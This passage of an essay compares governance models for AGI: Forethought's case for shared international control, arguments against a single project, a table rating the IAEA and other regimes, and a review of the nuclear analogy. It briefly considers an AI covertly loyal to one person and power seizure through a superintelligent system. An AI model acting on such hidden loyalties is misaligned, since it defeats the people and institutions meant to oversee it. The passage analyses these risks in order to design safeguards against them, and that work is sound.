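Even if all these objections are correct, an international body might be more accountable than whoever would control AGI without one. Forethought's case begins with the possibility that AI rapidly improves itself. The first project to build AGI would decide what values the system followed, and could soon have a superintelligence that nobody else could match. The project might then automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from developing their own superintelligence, so that whoever ran it would in effect govern the world.

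Forethought argues that company law was never designed for the kind of power AGI would bring. A private AGI would probably follow either the company's chief executive or its governance rules. Even if it followed the rules, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Otherwise, the largest shareholders, a tiny part of humanity, would have control.

A company would at least have a government above it, which could monitor it and take it over by force. Forethought accepts that this makes a company the least likely of the three kinds of project to become a world government. But it expects the company's project to turn into a hurried national one, with no other country able to stop the government from becoming authoritarian.

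In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought also reasons that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each leader had a 5% chance of wanting to seize power. If one country acted alone, the risk would be 5%. If six of nine countries had to agree to unlock the model, and their leaders' intentions were independent, the risk would fall to about one in a million. But this holds only if no country can bypass the locks. A US president who could copy the model while it was running on American soil would not need the other countries' agreement.

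Forethought also published much of the case against centralisation. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to recognise each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to offer customers better access and stronger assurances of safety. With only one project, it would be easier to build an AI secretly loyal to a particular person without anyone noticing.

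A treaty could replace some of this pressure, for example by letting several companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the project could later withdraw that permission, whereas a developer with real rivals has to keep competing to survive. The 2024 note mainly considers a project close to the US government, so giving foreign governments real vetoes would address part of its criticism, but customers would still have no other AGI to use.

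People also limit governments' power by leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states must expose their future leaders to freer countries to avoid falling behind, which can weaken the next generation's faith in the system. A world government would have no rival countries to keep up with.

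These warnings apply much more to a monopoly on AGI than to a regulator that licenses several developers. Under ISIA, someone who disliked the training limit could not escape it by moving, but could still move to a country with a better government. Bostrom's model would also leave room for competing companies.

The disagreement depends largely on how quickly one developer could pull ahead. If several remain close, their rivalry is a useful check that a single project would remove. If the first to build AGI soon becomes unbeatable, that check will disappear anyway, and Forethought's case for shared control becomes much stronger. Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast or concentrated progress would be, and presents its conclusions as considerations rather than a verdict.

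### Ratings of the IAEA as a model

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost rated six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on criteria from political theory. The paper's table compares the IAEA with the EU's AI Act and leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

| Criterion | What it asks | IAEA | EU AI Act | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
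| Legitimacy | Do those subject to decisions get reasons they could accept? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Strong | Strained | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop what the arrangement governs? | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively challenge decisions? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
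| Subsidiarity | Does each level of government handle what it does best? | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Can the arrangement withstand the failure of one part? | Adequate | Adequate | Failing |

The ratings support the argument that an international body could be better than leaving companies to supervise themselves, but they are less reassuring about democratic control. The IAEA is rated "strong" for accountability because inspectors can measure what states do, the Board can question those states, and the Security Council can punish them. This makes states accountable to the agency without making the agency accountable to voters. Its "adequate" rating for legitimacy rests largely on the consent of states, democratic or not. Rost finds the IAEA strained on non-domination, the criterion closest to the democratic complaint, partly because five countries keep nuclear weapons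 while others are not allowed to have them.

Even the good rating for accountability might not carry over to AI. Someone testing an advanced model may need to understand abilities that no human has, whereas a nuclear inspector does not need to be as capable as the thing under inspection. Rost rated the IAEA on its nuclear work, so the scores do not predict how an AI inspectorate would perform. He also cannot tell whether voluntary commitments score badly because the AI is so capable or because the commitments have no force. He left out China's regulation because he could not read the Chinese sources.

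*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. They raise the objections that Belfield answers, and add that private companies lead AI research. Many recommend combining features of several institutions instead of copying one.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts for analysing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what is likely to fail. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study included in the review, find that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. That suggests a binding AI agreement may have to wait until the United States and China see a similar shared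 interest.

Hatz reviewed only works in English and excluded those that made no recommendations for AI or did not examine a nuclear case closely enough. These exclusions probably favour authors who find the comparison useful. She groups the works under early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no category for democratic control. A government planning an IAEA for AI would therefore find much more advice in this literature on verifying an agreement than on how voters could change it.
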